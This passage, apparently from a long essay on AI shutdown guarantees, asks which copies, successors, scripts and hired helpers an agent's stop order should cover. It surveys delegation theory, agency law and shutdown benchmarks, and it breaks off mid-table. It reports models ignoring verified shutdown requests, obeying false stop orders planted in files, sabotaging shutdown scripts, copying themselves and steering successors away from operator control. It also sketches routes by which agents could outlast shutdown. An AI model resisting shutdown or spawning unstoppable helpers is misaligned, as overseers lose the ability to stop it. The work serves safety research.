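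*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026) is a much larger test. It cuts off a record of an AI agent at work, inserts a request to shut down, and asks a model to continue from there. The model can agree, postpone, refuse, or ask for a check of the request's digital signature, which shows whether the request really comes from the operator. The test uses 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work) and SWE-chat (recorded conversations with software developers). With seven models, six wordings of the request and ten positions in each record, this made 63,000 trials.

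Most models nearly always agreed to stop. Non-compliance was most common on Terminal-Bench 2, at 3.6% overall, compared with 1.4% for the recorded developer conversations and 0.8% for the software repairs. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7% on Terminal-Bench 2, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% in every setting. Some models kept working even after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine, often because they prioritized the task.

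Biyani and colleagues score only the model's reply. They block any commands the model issues for the task, and they note that a reply agreeing to stop "does not establish a lasting process shutdown". The tests replay recorded sessions and never interrupt a live process. If the recorded agent had started a background job, that job would not be running during the test, and the test would not check for it.

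The scoring can penalize an agent for trying to stop its helpers. A model that postpones its shutdown counts as non-compliant, and on the two benchmarks so does one that replies with a command instead of a decision. Suppose the purchasing agent responded to the request with a command to delete its nightly script, intending to stop right after. It would score worse than an agent that agreed to stop at once and left the script in place. The rule is reasonable for testing whether models obey promptly, since a model that wanted to keep working might also say "I just need to finish something." But a low rate of non-compliance on this test is no evidence that an agent's helpers would stop too.

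Biyani and colleagues also ran a separate set of trials that is relevant to helpers, in which the shutdown requests arrived as plain text with no signature to check. Non-compliance on Terminal-Bench 2 rose to 47.5% for Qwen, and from 0% to 23% for Fable 5. They also planted false shutdown requests in files and query results that the models read while working. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rarely disobeyed genuine requests, stopped for 26 of 32 false ones, and Qwen stopped for none. A stop order that the purchasing agent forwarded to the negotiating model would probably arrive as plain text too, so the negotiating model might ignore a genuine order or obey a false one from the supplier.

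A test of created agents would have to let a model start real processes and then search for any still running after shutdown, which requires a rule for recognising them. The table shows where each model or test places the agent boundary and what it assumes there.

| Model or test | Place of the boundary | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Soares and colleagues | How the shutdown utility depends on the first action | Programmers can score each action by what it leaves running |
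| Carey and Everitt | The variable S | Somebody knows which processes S covers |
| Holtman | The reward after the button press | Agents will want to keep their sub-agents stoppable |
| Nayebi | The command spawn(θ) | Created agents come from this command and inherit their creator's values |
| Hudson | The set A_NRC | Designers know which actions belong to it |
| Thornley | The length of a trajectory | It is clear when "the agent" has shut down |
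| Schlatter and colleagues | Answers to further questions | A model that answers no more questions has stopped |
| Biyani and colleagues | The reply to one request | A model that agrees to stop has stopped |

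## What delegation is

The purchasing agent delegated part of its own work to the negotiating model and part to the courier, though it created neither. Perhaps a shutdown guarantee should cover them or not depending on whether the agent delegated work to them, rather than whether it created them.

An agent delegates when it leaves part of its task to another system or person and relies on them to do it. Causing something to happen is not enough. An agent whose order empties a warehouse and delays a hospital's filters hasn't delegated anything, because the delay was not part of its task. Using a tool is usually not delegation either. When the agent adds up quotes in a spreadsheet, it chooses the figures and decides what to do with the total. An agent that asks a supplier for a price still has to do the buying. And if it advises a buyer at another company to order before prices rise, a buyer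 who takes the advice is still doing their own job.

All of these distinctions have cases that are hard to classify. Someone who asks another person to find out who sells the cheapest filters is requesting information but also handing over a search. The nightly script is a tool that keeps working when nobody is using it. An adviser can use advice to get somebody to do what the adviser wants done, which already counts as delegation on one well-known account.

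### Exploiting, inducing and agreeing

That account comes from Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone's *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems* (1998). People often described a software agent as something that carries out a task on somebody's behalf, and the two thought this description needed a theory of delegation. Their basic idea, given in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (1999), is that agent A delegates to agent B when A's plan includes something B does, whether A needs B's help or merely prefers it. The theory distinguishes weak, mild and strict delegation by how A comes to count on B.

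In weak delegation, A exploits something that B will do anyway. Suppose a supplier cuts its prices every Friday to clear stock, and the purchasing agent schedules its order for Friday. The agent wants the lower price, believes that the supplier can and will offer it in time, and prefers to get it this way, so it plans on the sale and doesn't try to bring the price down itself. These conditions are sufficient, and they concern only the agent's own beliefs and goals, so the supplier need not know about the agent's plan. *Delegation and mental states*, a set of slides that formalizes the theory in logic, gives the example of Gabriela, who expects her flatmate to clean the bathroom.

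In mild delegation, an agent also influences what the other party does, but still without a request or agreement. For example, the purchasing agent might let a supplier see a rival's lower quote, expecting a discount in response. The supplier has its own reasons for giving the discount, but it would have kept its price if it hadn't seen the quote.

Strict delegation rests on an agreement, as when the courier accepts the job of fetching the sample batch. Both sides then know that the agent is counting on the courier, and the courier intends to do the job and has a commitment to the agent. Falcone and Castelfranchi call the courier's part "adoption". One party adopts another's goal if it has the goal because the other does, and only for as long as the other does.

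Weak delegation would be a poor guide to what must stop. The Friday sale counts as delegated, but the supplier won't cancel it when one customer shuts down an agent, and nobody needs it to. *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2000) treats relying on something's action as delegating to it, whether or not it can have beliefs or goals. This covers the nightly script, as it should, but also the sorting machine at the post office.

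*Delegation as a communicative act* avoids this problem with a rival view, which treats delegation as a speech act, something one party does by addressing another, like promising or ordering. A buyer who waits for Friday has addressed nobody, so this view excludes weak delegation. Unfortunately, it probably also excludes the nightly script, because a scheduler entry has no listener.

Some of the hardest cases in the shutdown literature, such as Holtman's subsidised club of engine builders, are cases of mild delegation. The term correctly describes how the builders' work began, but it doesn't determine whether anybody has to end that work.

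Adoption looks more promising, since a helper that has a goal only while someone else has it should drop the goal when that person does. But an agent that shuts down hasn't decided against the filters. The courier might reasonably suppose that the job still needs doing, unless they adopted the goal from the head of purchasing and learn that the head of purchasing no longer has it. The copies want 10,000 filters because the original's goal is now their own. They haven't adopted the goal in this sense, so the original's shutdown gives them no reason to stop.

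### How much the delegate decides

Any of these kinds of delegation can leave more or less for the delegate to decide. "Collect box 14 from bay 3 at four o'clock" is closed delegation, in which A specifies the whole task and B just carries it out. "Get us some samples" is open, because B has to find a plan and choose between alternatives. An instruction can also leave the timing open, as in "fetch more when we seem to be running low". Falcone and Castelfranchi call the decisions left to B its discretion and argue that some discretion is unavoidable, since any autonomous delegate must at least monitor and adjust its own actions. Discretion is also useful, because A often lacks the local and current knowledge the job requires.

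If only delegates with real discretion had to stop, because they are the ones that resemble agents, the nightly script would be exempt. Its task is completely closed, but it will still buy filters tonight. Discretion matters more for finding the delegates. If A doesn't know what plan B chose, and B doesn't know the rest of A's plan, they can carry out a plan that nobody knows in full. Falcone and Castelfranchi point out that at least one agent will know each part of it. A principal who wants to stop everything may therefore have to reach each delegate to learn about the next.

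Discretion also makes a delegate's response to a stop less predictable. Falcone and Castelfranchi write that the more intelligent and autonomous a delegate is, the less quickly and passively "obedient" it is. They describe helpers that do more than they were asked, helpers that get the requested result by a different route, and "hyper-critical" helpers that abandon the request to protect an interest the client had overlooked. A hyper-critical negotiator might break off a deal on noticing that the company was overpaying, or it might finish the deal after a stop order because it had decided that a building full of tenants needs clean air.

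The delegate's work also needs checking, which Falcone and Castelfranchi call "control". They list four arrangements: A checks, B checks, a third agent checks, or nobody does. If the purchasing agent does the checking itself, shutting it down leaves the courier unsupervised. In law and in work on shutdown, "control" usually means the power to direct or stop an activity, and that is its meaning below.

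### Delegation in logic

Logicians who study action write "a brings it about that p" as E_a p. *Non-normal modalities in variants of Linear Logic* (2015) lists four principles that such logics typically share:

1. If a brings it about that p, then p is true.
2. Nobody can bring about a tautology, for example that the filters either arrive or don't.
3. If a brings about p and q together, then a brings about "p and q".
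4. If p and q are logically equivalent, bringing about one is the same as bringing about the other.

By principle 1, E_a p is true only if a succeeds in bringing about p. A courier still on the road has not yet brought it about that the samples are at the office. *A Simple Logic of Cohesive Group Agency* (Troquard, 2025) therefore uses a second operator for trying, which can be true of an agent that fails.

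These operators apply to one agent at a time, and delegation involves at least two. Santos, Jones and Carmo (1997), in *Action concepts for describing organised interaction*, used modal logic to separate direct from indirect action, and successful action from action that may not succeed. Logicians then had to decide whether someone who acts through another also acts. Norman and Reed (2009), in *A Logic of Delegation*, think so. Their operator means "is responsible for achieving" rather than "brings about", but we can write their axiom with the same letter E:

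E_x E_y p → E_x p

In words, if x is responsible for y's being responsible for achieving p, then x is responsible for achieving p. For example, if the purchasing agent (x) is responsible for the courier (y) getting the samples to the office, then the agent is responsible for the samples being there (p). The philosopher Brian Chellas had introduced an axiom of this form, based on an old legal maxim that whoever acts through another acts himself.

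In Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff's theory, one agent can never see to it that another agent sees to something, because every combination of different agents' choices is possible. The courier can refuse whatever the purchasing agent offers. E_x E_y p is therefore false whenever x and y are different agents. Other logics allow indirect action but assume that it excludes direct action. Dignum and Dignum (2018) object to that assumption in *A Logic of Agent Organizations*. The disagreement with Belnap and Perloff is about whether a free choice by the delegate breaks the connection between the delegator and the result. This matters for deciding whom to blame for a bad purchase, but it matters less at the moment of shutdown, because a courier who freely chose the errand is still driving to the warehouse.

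Norman and Reed's formula can't express that moment. It doesn't represent time, so it can't represent when the button is pressed. Dignum and Dignum criticise many formal models of organisations for neglecting time in this way. Principle 1 also makes E_x E_y p true only once the samples have reached the office, so the formula describes finished errands but not ones that somebody could still call off.

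Norman and Reed do add time, with an operator F for "at some point in a possible future". E_x F E_y p means that x is responsible for y being responsible, at some such point, for achieving p. This covers the courier on the road, but it doesn't distinguish a delivery before a stop from one after it. One could add a symbol for shutdown and write that x is responsible for a possible future in which x has stopped and y afterwards achieves p. That describes the worry well, but since F requires only one possible future, the formula could hold even for a courier who will almost certainly get the message and turn back.

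Troquard's definition of successful assistance has a different problem. Under this definition, one agent assists another if the other tries to do something and the first brings it about that the other succeeds if it tries. Once the purchasing agent has shut down, it is no longer trying to get anything, so the courier stops assisting it at that moment, even though the courier is still delivering the same box. Switching off the agent would therefore be enough to keep a guarantee that all assistance to it would end.

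### The legal subagent and its AI counterparts

Lawyers have long had to deal with agents who appoint further agents. For the United States, the standard summary is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006). It is a secondary source rather than a statute, but as Oxford Law Blogs (2025) notes, the institute's Restatements have shaped the subject since the first appeared in 1933. Section 1.01 defines agency as a relationship in which a principal agrees that an agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. Section 3.15 builds on this to define a subagent, with four conditions:

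1. The subagent is a person, which in law includes companies and other bodies that can have rights and duties.
2. An agent appoints the subagent. A courier whom the head of purchasing hires directly is not one, even if the agent gives the courier instructions.
3. The subagent's job is to perform functions that the agent agreed to perform for the principal. Someone hired for the agent's private business doesn't qualify.
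4. The appointing agent is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does.

The section adds that the subagent is an agent of both the appointing agent and the principal, and that an agent may appoint a subagent only with actual or apparent authority. Roughly, an agent has actual authority if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it to act this way. It has apparent authority if the principal has given outsiders reason to believe it is authorized. Responsibility towards outsiders is separate from condition 4. Under *Ca. Civ. Code § 2351*, for instance, the original agent is not responsible to outsiders for what a lawfully appointed subagent does.

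Under a literal reading of the definition, the purchasing agent has no subagents, because a program is not a person and can't appoint one. An American model statute uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without human review, but Kleinberger's textbook on agency law (2011) calls the term an oxymoron.

The definition is a useful model for AI systems because it places the subagent under the principal's control as well as the appointing agent's. The principal can therefore give the stop order directly, without needing the agent that has just shut down. But the order ends the subagent's authority, and its activity may continue after that. Under section 3.10, a principal's revocation takes effect when the other party has notice of it, so a courier who hasn't heard is still entitled to carry on. The definition also requires the agent to have authority to appoint a subagent, so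 a helper hired against the agent's instructions may not count as one, even though it is the helper the principal would most want to stop.

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind define intelligent delegation as a sequence of decisions about allocating tasks that includes a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability, clear roles and boundaries, clear intent, and ways for the parties to establish trust. Their definition is not restricted to persons. Either party can be a human or an AI, and the delegate can be a specialist model with little agency of its own. They normally presume a task too complex for a routine part of a program, which seems to exclude the nightly script.

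This is a standard for delegating well, so it can't by itself determine what must stop. An agent that prompts a model with vague instructions and no thought about who is accountable has not delegated intelligently, but the model may still be negotiating.

The two definitions also differ on how the principal relates to agents further down a chain. In the Restatement, the principal has a relationship with the subagent. In Tomašev and colleagues' example, A delegates to B and B passes part of the task to C, but A may have no contract with C, and B may not want A to know who C is. Tomašev and colleagues propose that B monitor C and send A signed reports. A then depends on B to find out what C is doing, which is a weakness if B has just shut down.

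Their rules on permissions help more. An agent that delegates a task should pass on only the permissions the task needs. If monitoring detects suspicious behaviour, the system should cancel the permissions along the whole chain. A principal could use the same mechanism to keep undiscovered helpers out of the company's accounts. It would not stop a helper that needs no permissions, such as one that negotiates prices by email.

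Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that a contract can name a backup agent, which takes over automatically if the first delegate fails to prove its progress by a deadline. This could defeat a shutdown, because an agent that has shut down will miss the deadline and trigger the backup. They treat cancelling a task as a separate event and suggest contract terms to cover it, so the principal's shutdown button would have to cancel the task as well as end the agent's process.

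*Overlaying Governance* (2026) models delegation on contract law, where it means transferring contractual duties to another party. The paper lists ways to restrict the authority that a human gives an AI agent, including conditions, expiry dates, approval by several principals, and a limit on how many times agents can pass the authority on. Suppose the purchasing agent may delegate to five helpers, and each of them may delegate to five more, which may not delegate further. The principal has at most 5 + 25 = 30 delegates to stop. These limits make the set of delegates finite and easy to list, but the set includes only helpers that received authority in the approved way.

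### Authority, reliance and control

These definitions differ partly because they rest on different relations, namely authority, reliance and control. Authority is permission that comes from the principal, directly or through others. An agent relies on something if its plan counts on it. Control is the power to stop or redirect something. The purchasing agent example shows that these relations are distinct, but they are easy to treat as the single idea of working for someone because they can occur together. In a well-run office, for instance, an employee's assistant has the employer's permission, does work that the employee counts on, and stops when told to.

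The agent can give someone authority without relying on them. Suppose it sends a second courier a company card in case the first falls ill, and the first does the job. The agent's plan never depended on the second courier, but the card still works and the courier still has permission to use it. The agent can also rely on someone who has no authority from the principal, as when it hires a courier after the head of purchasing has forbidden it to hire anybody.

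An agent can rely on people it can't control. Once the agent places an order that the supplier won't cancel, it relies on the warehouse staff to pack the filters, but nobody at the property company can stop them. The agent may also control processes that its plan doesn't depend on. For example, its login to a shared server may let it end any job there, including the payroll.

Authority and control are easy to confuse because withdrawing permission often stops the work. In an example from *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), Alice allows an AI agent to trade up to $50,000 between two set times, and she can revoke this permission early. If the exchange checks permissions before every trade, revoking the permission stops the trading. Otherwise, the agent can keep trading without authority. The night cleaner can stop the agent by unplugging the machine it runs on, despite having no authority over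 it.

A guarantee that covered only helpers with all three relations would miss the two extra couriers and the warehouse order, but extending it to anything with at least one of the relations would also cover the Friday sale and the payroll.

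## Copies, successors and internal search processes

Authority, reliance and control are relations between two parties, so they can help to define a subagent only where there is a second party. The courier is clearly a second party, but it is less clear that there is one when the purchasing agent runs in three copies, replaces itself with an updated version, or searches through plans.

### One agent in three places, or three agents

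The purchasing agent and its two copies run on the same weights, the numbers a model acquires in training that determine how it responds. If a stop order reaches only one of the three, whether the other two should also stop depends on what counts as the agent. Philosophers have recently proposed several candidates. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) compare them in *Where is the Mind?*, asking which entity, if any, has the beliefs and desires that people attribute to a language model. That question matters for deciding whether an AI system has interests worth protecting. A shutdown guarantee has to define the agent for a different purpose, so the best choice may be different.

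The largest candidate is the model itself, meaning the function that a particular architecture and set of weights define. The three buyers would then be one agent, and an order to one would be an order to every process running those weights, including those working for other companies. David Chalmers rejects this candidate in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. According to Beckmann and Butlin's summary, he argues that a model is abstract and might not be running anywhere, that it doesn't change during a conversation, and that its behaviour varies too much between contexts for any one description to fit. The first reason applies to shutdown too, because somebody can stop every process running a model but can't stop an abstract function.

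Another candidate is the physical instance, a piece of hardware running the model for some period. This would suit a shutdown guarantee because hardware can be switched off. However, a provider may process successive steps of a conversation in New York, Texas and California, and a single processor may handle many customers' conversations at once. Switching off one machine might interrupt other customers' conversations while the buyer carried on elsewhere. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) describes a similar problem in forecasting how many AI individuals there will be. It considers counting computations instead, which avoids having to tell individuals apart. A guarantee could likewise promise that the computing charged to the purchasing account will fall to zero. That would cover all three buyers, but not a helper whose computing somebody else pays for.

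The recent literature leans towards the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs on a single conversation, whatever hardware does the work. On this view there are three buyers, and an order to one stops only that one. Beckmann and Butlin consider the virtual instance the strongest of the established candidates. Chalmers prefers the thread, a series of virtual instances in which each takes over the conversation from the one before. The two differ when a service switches models partway through a conversation, for example from a standard model to one that reasons at length, because the switch ends the virtual instance but not the thread. An order addressed to a virtual instance could lapse if the service switched models just after it arrived, so a principal would do better to address it to the thread.

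However, threads can branch. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs*, a paper on how the law should identify AI agents, that a copy may include only the weights, the weights and the instructions, or the whole conversation so far as well. All three buyers continue one thread if the purchasing agent started its copies with its own conversation, but there are three threads if it started them with an empty one. An agent that wanted a copy to survive could choose whichever method put the copy outside the guarantee.

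The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks even a single conversation contains no lasting individual. A language model processes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and Birch argues that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights link one step to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model also uses stored intermediate results. In Llama 3 70B, the computation at the 101st token draws on 8 channels in each of 80 layers for each of the 100 earlier tokens, or 64,000 separate streams of information. This is a good argument about minds, but it makes little difference to the head of purchasing, because the buying continues if the next step runs, whether or not the same individual is doing it.

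Arbel and colleagues count agents by their goals. They want the law to be able to penalise AI agents directly, and a penalty deters an agent only if it affects something the agent cares about. They imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, and a public that blames Anna for whatever either of them does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna doesn't deter Betty, and the law has to treat them as two agents. If both are content as long as either one gets what she wants, punishing only one deters neither, so the law should treat them as a single agent.

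The three buyers are one agent by this standard if each has the goal that the company get 10,000 filters, no matter which of them buys the filters. A shutdown order to one should then stop all three. The case for this is even stronger if they share a memory, such as a common file of quotes, because the other two would have everything the stopped buyer had learned.

That is probably what most people would want from the button, but goals are hard to observe. As Arbel and colleagues note, two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals, or behave differently while pursuing the same one. Some goals also require the agent to achieve them itself. Someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro isn't satisfied when a friend climbs it. If each buyer wants to be the one that gets the filters, there are three rival agents, even though their weights are identical. Grouping agents by shared goals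 can also be too broad. If the company had separately hired another firm's AI agent to buy the same filters, that agent would count as part of the purchasing agent too.

### How models treat their own copies

Whether a model accepts shutdown may depend on what it considers part of itself. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained five models on statements about what the word "I" refers to. One version of each model learned that it was its weights. Other versions learned that they were the running process, the family of related models, their goal, or their preferences. The statements expressed no wishes or value judgements. Hao and Ho then asked each version whether it would approve a proposal to shut down its current deployment, delete the parameters there, and hand its work to an identical deployment elsewhere.

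The original models approved 47% of the time. Approval rose to 74% in the versions that identified with their weights or family, 84% in those that identified with their preferences and 95% in those that identified with their goal. Approval fell to 11% in the versions that identified with the running process. When the replacement was an unrelated model, approval fell to 18% for the weights versions and 52% for the goal versions.

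These models were most willing to stop when copies would keep running, which is when stopping would achieve the least. A purchasing agent that identified with its goal might accept the evening's stop order because two copies would still be buying filters. The versions that identified with something a copy could share also approved copying themselves 42% to 53% of the time, though the copy served no purpose. The original models did so 15% of the time, and the running-process versions 24%. A developer who chose a self-description because it made the model accept stop orders more readily might therefore get a model that is more inclined to copy itself.

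The models gave all of these answers to hypothetical multiple-choice questions and had no tools to act with. Arbel and colleagues cite some behavioural evidence from an earlier experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, in which models could sabotage a shutdown script. Telling a model that the computer held its only copy increased sabotage somewhat in the models that already resisted. This also suggests that some models treat the survival of a copy as relevant to their own shutdown.

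A shutdown guarantee doesn't require philosophers to agree on what counts as one agent. Beckmann and Butlin accept that there may be no single correct answer, and they cite work arguing that people can count language models at different levels in different contexts. The company could have one order that ends a single conversation and another that ends every process started for the filter purchase. This would also let the principal stop either one copy or all of them, which is awkward for Thornley's proposal. The company would need a record of which processes belong to the purchase, but it wouldn't need to know whether they are one agent or three.

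### From updating memory to building a replacement

A copy runs alongside the original agent, whereas a successor takes over from it. Suppose that at noon the purchasing agent adds a note to its memory saying that suppliers dislike it when buyers break off talks, so it should finish any negotiation before stopping. At one o'clock it edits its own code to check the shutdown button every hour instead of every second. At two it writes a new program with a better negotiating method, hands the task to it, and shuts itself down. Any of these changes could allow a purchase to go through after the button is pressed, although most people would call the note learning, the edit self-modification, and the new program a successor.

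Even technically, editing a program differs little from starting a new one. Many programs load their code when they start, so an edit takes effect only after a restart, which ends the old process and begins a new one.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on, says that an agent can improve itself by making tools, making successors or learning over time. It argues that there is "no deep difference" between building a successor that shares your goals and keeping your own goals the same. An embedded agent's future self is another part of the environment that its present actions affect. If that is right, a requirement that successors obey shutdown commands should also cover the ways an agent influences its future self, including the note written at noon.

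The agent would then have to judge how its future self, or its successor, will respond to a stop order. This is difficult if the successor is more capable, since an agent that could work out all of the successor's decisions would have little need for a successor. *Embedded Agency* compares the problem to planning a drive through an unfamiliar city, where you choose the route in advance but trust yourself to work out the details on the way. An agent may reasonably trust its successor to negotiate well without knowing what the successor will do if someone presses the shutdown button mid-deal.

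An agent's successors may also lack its safety features. *Embedded Agency* discusses a design called a quantilizer, which limits the harm from a flawed goal by choosing at random from, say, the best 1% of a trusted set of actions instead of taking the best one. A quantilizer has no special reason to keep this restraint when it improves itself or builds a new agent. Similarly, the indifferent agent described by Soares and colleagues has no special reason to preserve its shutdown behavior.

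It is unclear what an administrator should check to detect a successor. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) separates an agent's identity into three layers: its implementation (such as memory slots and tool permissions), the goals and plans that constrain its behaviour, and what it says about itself. The program that starts at two o'clock may have entirely new code but keep the purchasing agent's name and plan. The noon note changes how the agent will behave when it should stop, but not its code or name. An administrator who checked only one layer would miss at least one of these changes.

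Hao and Ho's results suggest that it would be unwise to exempt successors as continuations of the same agent, because models were less likely to leave a human operator in charge of a successor that could count as themselves. In another of their scenarios, a model that is about to retire has built a more capable successor. It can make the successor follow the operator, make it put the retired model's instructions first, or train it as a continuation of itself. The original models chose the operator 96% of the time. The versions that identified with their family, goal or preferences did so only 41% to 46% of the time, and chose to continue themselves 43% to 48% of the time. Those that identified with their weights or the running process, neither of which the successor could share, chose the operator about 85% of the time.

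One could avoid classifying these changes by testing the button after each one. This would probably catch the edit that makes the agent check the button once an hour. It is less likely to catch the note, because only a test during a negotiation would reveal the delay, and an agent may write hundreds of notes a day.

### Armstrong's shares

An agent can also restrict what happens later without changing itself or building anything. Armstrong gives the example of an AI whose goal is to maximize the number of paperclips, but whose operators may later change that goal to staples. It can promote paperclips by buying shares in General Paperclips, and staples by buying shares in Staples United.

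Suppose that an AI does its own investing. It can buy General Paperclips shares on terms that rule out any further trades (option A), or buy them with the right to sell later and buy Staples United instead (option B). Now suppose that it leaves the investing to a subagent. For A, it creates one that will always pursue paperclips, and for B, a corrigible one that the operators can switch to staples. Armstrong points out that each option is effectively the same whether the AI invests directly or through a subagent. In most toy models, one can replace a set of options with a choice of subagents, or vice versa.

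This is a problem for any rule that forbids only unstoppable subagents. Such a rule would bar the purchasing agent from writing its nightly script, but the agent could still sign a contract that obliges a supplier to deliver filters every night for a year, because signing a contract does not create a subagent.

Armstrong concludes that the requirement must cover keeping later decisions open as well as subagents. But an agent that prefers to keep its options open may still do great damage. Armstrong adds options C and D, which both slightly increase paperclips but drastically reduce staples. In C, for example, the AI gets a few more shares in General Paperclips, but Staples United is destroyed along with most of the rest of the world. B and D have two rows each in the table because they leave the AI a later choice between paperclips and staples.

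| Option | Later choice | Paperclip score | Staple score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 100 | 0 |
| B | Paperclips | 100 | 0 |
| B | Staples | 0 | 100 |
| C | None | 101 | −1,000,000 |
| D | Paperclips | 101 | −1,000,000 |
| D | Staples | 0 | −999,000 |

Option D leaves the AI the most flexibility, since its later choice can still change the staple score by 1,000, compared with 100 under B. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the operators will switch the goal to staples. Judged by whichever goal the AI ends up with, B scores 100 either way. D scores 101 if the goal stays the same and −999,000 if it changes, an average of about −989,000. An AI that cares only about paperclips and flexibility will still choose D.

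Armstrong answers that the AI must give at least a little weight from the start to staples and to any other goal it might later receive. The purchasing agent would have to care about whatever the head of purchasing might want tomorrow while it buys filters today. This demands far more than a rule about which programs the agent may start, and it is harder to write down.

The equivalence is limited because it relies on toy models, which list every situation that can arise. In such a model, a subagent amounts to a table of what to do in each situation, and the original agent could fill in the same table itself. Ten yes-or-no events produce 2^10 = 1,024 situations, and forty produce about a trillion. Nobody can write a contract that covers a trillion situations, but a capable negotiator can deal with whichever one comes up. If the supplier goes bankrupt, the nightly deliveries end, whereas a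 subagent would look for another supplier. Armstrong's argument shows that a rule against unstoppable subagents leaves a gap, but it doesn't show that subagents are no more dangerous than contracts.

### When a search becomes an optimizer

The purchasing agent's internal search generates thousands of plans and scores each one. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented explicitly inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because its designer did the searching. The purchasing agent's search meets the definition, though so far its only objective is the one the agent gave it.

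Hubinger and colleagues focus mainly on searches that nobody programmed. Training a neural network is a search through possible settings of its weights, and it may find a network that also works by searching. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer and its objective the mesa-objective. Training selects networks for good results, so it doesn't directly determine the mesa-objective.

Their example is a network that learns to reach doors in a maze. If every door in training is red, the network may learn to look for doors or to look for red things, and both will score equally well. The difference appears only in a maze with blue doors and other red objects. Similarly, suppose the purchasing agent trains a small network to propose plans, and every successful plan in the training data ends with an order. The network may learn to look for cheap filters or for ways to place an order. In the second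 case, it might still propose purchases when the best plan is to buy nothing.

The agent has then made something with its own objective, though it only meant to make a planning tool. This doesn't settle whether the network is a subagent. Hubinger and colleagues warn against reading "mesa-optimizer" as "subagent", because the term refers to the whole trained network, not a smaller agent inside it. They also usually assume that a simple algorithm does the training, and such an algorithm doesn't choose to create anything. In this example an agent ran the training, so the network is at least something the agent created.

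Whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal workings, so observing its behaviour may not be enough to tell. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines an agent that had no built-in planning method and was trained to solve the levels of a game. The researchers could read whole plans from its internal state and found signs that it considered variations on them, which suggests that it had learned to search. An inspector who listed only the searches written by programmers would have missed this one.

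Finding every search might not be enough to find every dangerous system, either. Hubinger and colleagues worry about systems that push consistently towards an unsafe goal. They assume that a search gives a system enough structure to do so, but acknowledge that it is unclear whether a search is necessary or sufficient for this.

### Parts with goals of their own

abramdemski and Garrabrant (2018), in *Subsystem Alignment*, discuss how the parts of an agent could work against each other, for example if one part tries to hold accurate beliefs and another tries to get things done. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that this assumes the parts have long-term goals. A part could instead pursue its subgoal for a limited time, with a limited set of actions, or by ordinary methods only. When Shah writes a post, the aim is to write a good one, and Shah doesn't keep checking how it serves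 any larger purpose. Nor does Shah polish every sentence until it can't be improved. It would be wrong to describe the part of Shah that writes posts as an agent with a lasting desire for the best possible post.

A reader of the post *Managed vs Unmanaged Agency* similarly doubted that a mind should be described as starting a new agent whenever it wants coffee or dinner. To this reader, it felt more like having a stack of things to do, with at most one in charge most of the time. On this view, a purchasing agent that spends ten minutes comparing price lists has moved on to the next item in its stack without creating a new agent.

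Shah's description fits many searches, but a limit in the instructions may not carry over to what the search finds. Garrabrant made a similar point when another reader asked how the part of a system responsible for beliefs could be too strong. An extreme version of that part might slightly falsify its picture of the world to trick the other parts into giving it more control, which it would then use to make the world more predictable. Designers would give it a more modest goal, such as having a picture more accurate than any slightly altered version of it. But at small scales the modest goal and the unlimited one favour the same behaviour, so a search for something that meets the modest goal might find something that pursues the unlimited one. Garrabrant called the scenario unrealistic and thought such a system was more likely to go wrong in some random direction.

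Another commenter, nostalgebraist, argued that designers can limit what a part is able to do. nostalgebraist works on a model that can only choose which items to show a user, and said that replacing it with a superhuman intelligence would do little harm if the replacement had the same limit. David Manheim replied that the problem is being unable to give a part the agent's full objective, and that this matters however intelligent the part is.

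Manheim's point explains why a search might return a bad plan, but a search can stop on time without understanding the agent's full objective. For shutdown, nostalgebraist's point is more useful. A search that can only send a ranking to a process that has already stopped will not buy any filters. But a plan can have large effects once somebody carries it out. *Embedded Agency* warns that a large and varied enough set of possibilities is bound to include some that work against whoever is searching it. The purchasing agent's search might give its top ranking to a plan that involves starting twenty more copies. If the agent follows that plan, the search has led to new agents without starting any itself.

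The two simple rules for internal searches both have drawbacks. One counts every search as a subagent, so the purchasing agent has to make sure that each will obey the shutdown button. If it scores 5,000 plans and compares 20 suppliers for each, it makes 100,000 comparisons, and registering them all with the shutdown system would take so long that the agent effectively couldn't plan. The other rule counts no searches as subagents. The agent could then move all its planning to a rented server, give the search there a goal and access to the ordering system, and truthfully report that it has no subagents. If that search uses a trained network, an optimizer with a different goal could also form without the agent intending it.

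A compromise would be to count a search as a subagent only if it can outlast the agent and its results can lead to action without a further decision by somebody else. This would cover the rented server only if it can place orders. It would also leave out a search that ends with the agent but whose results continue to have effects. For example, the search might lead the agent to give a broker a year's contract to buy filters on commission, and the broker would keep buying after both the search and the agent had ended.

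## Scripts, other AI models and hired humans

The purchasing agent's nightly script, negotiating model and courier are plainly separate from it, unlike its internal search. Each could be a tool the agent used, a delegate doing part of its work, or an independent party doing business with it. A shutdown guarantee has to treat these three roles differently.

### Four versions of a script

The table gives four versions of the nightly script that the purchasing agent might have written, each adding to the one before.

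| Version | What it does every night | If its usual supplier closes the account |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fixed order | Orders 200 filters from one supplier | The order fails |
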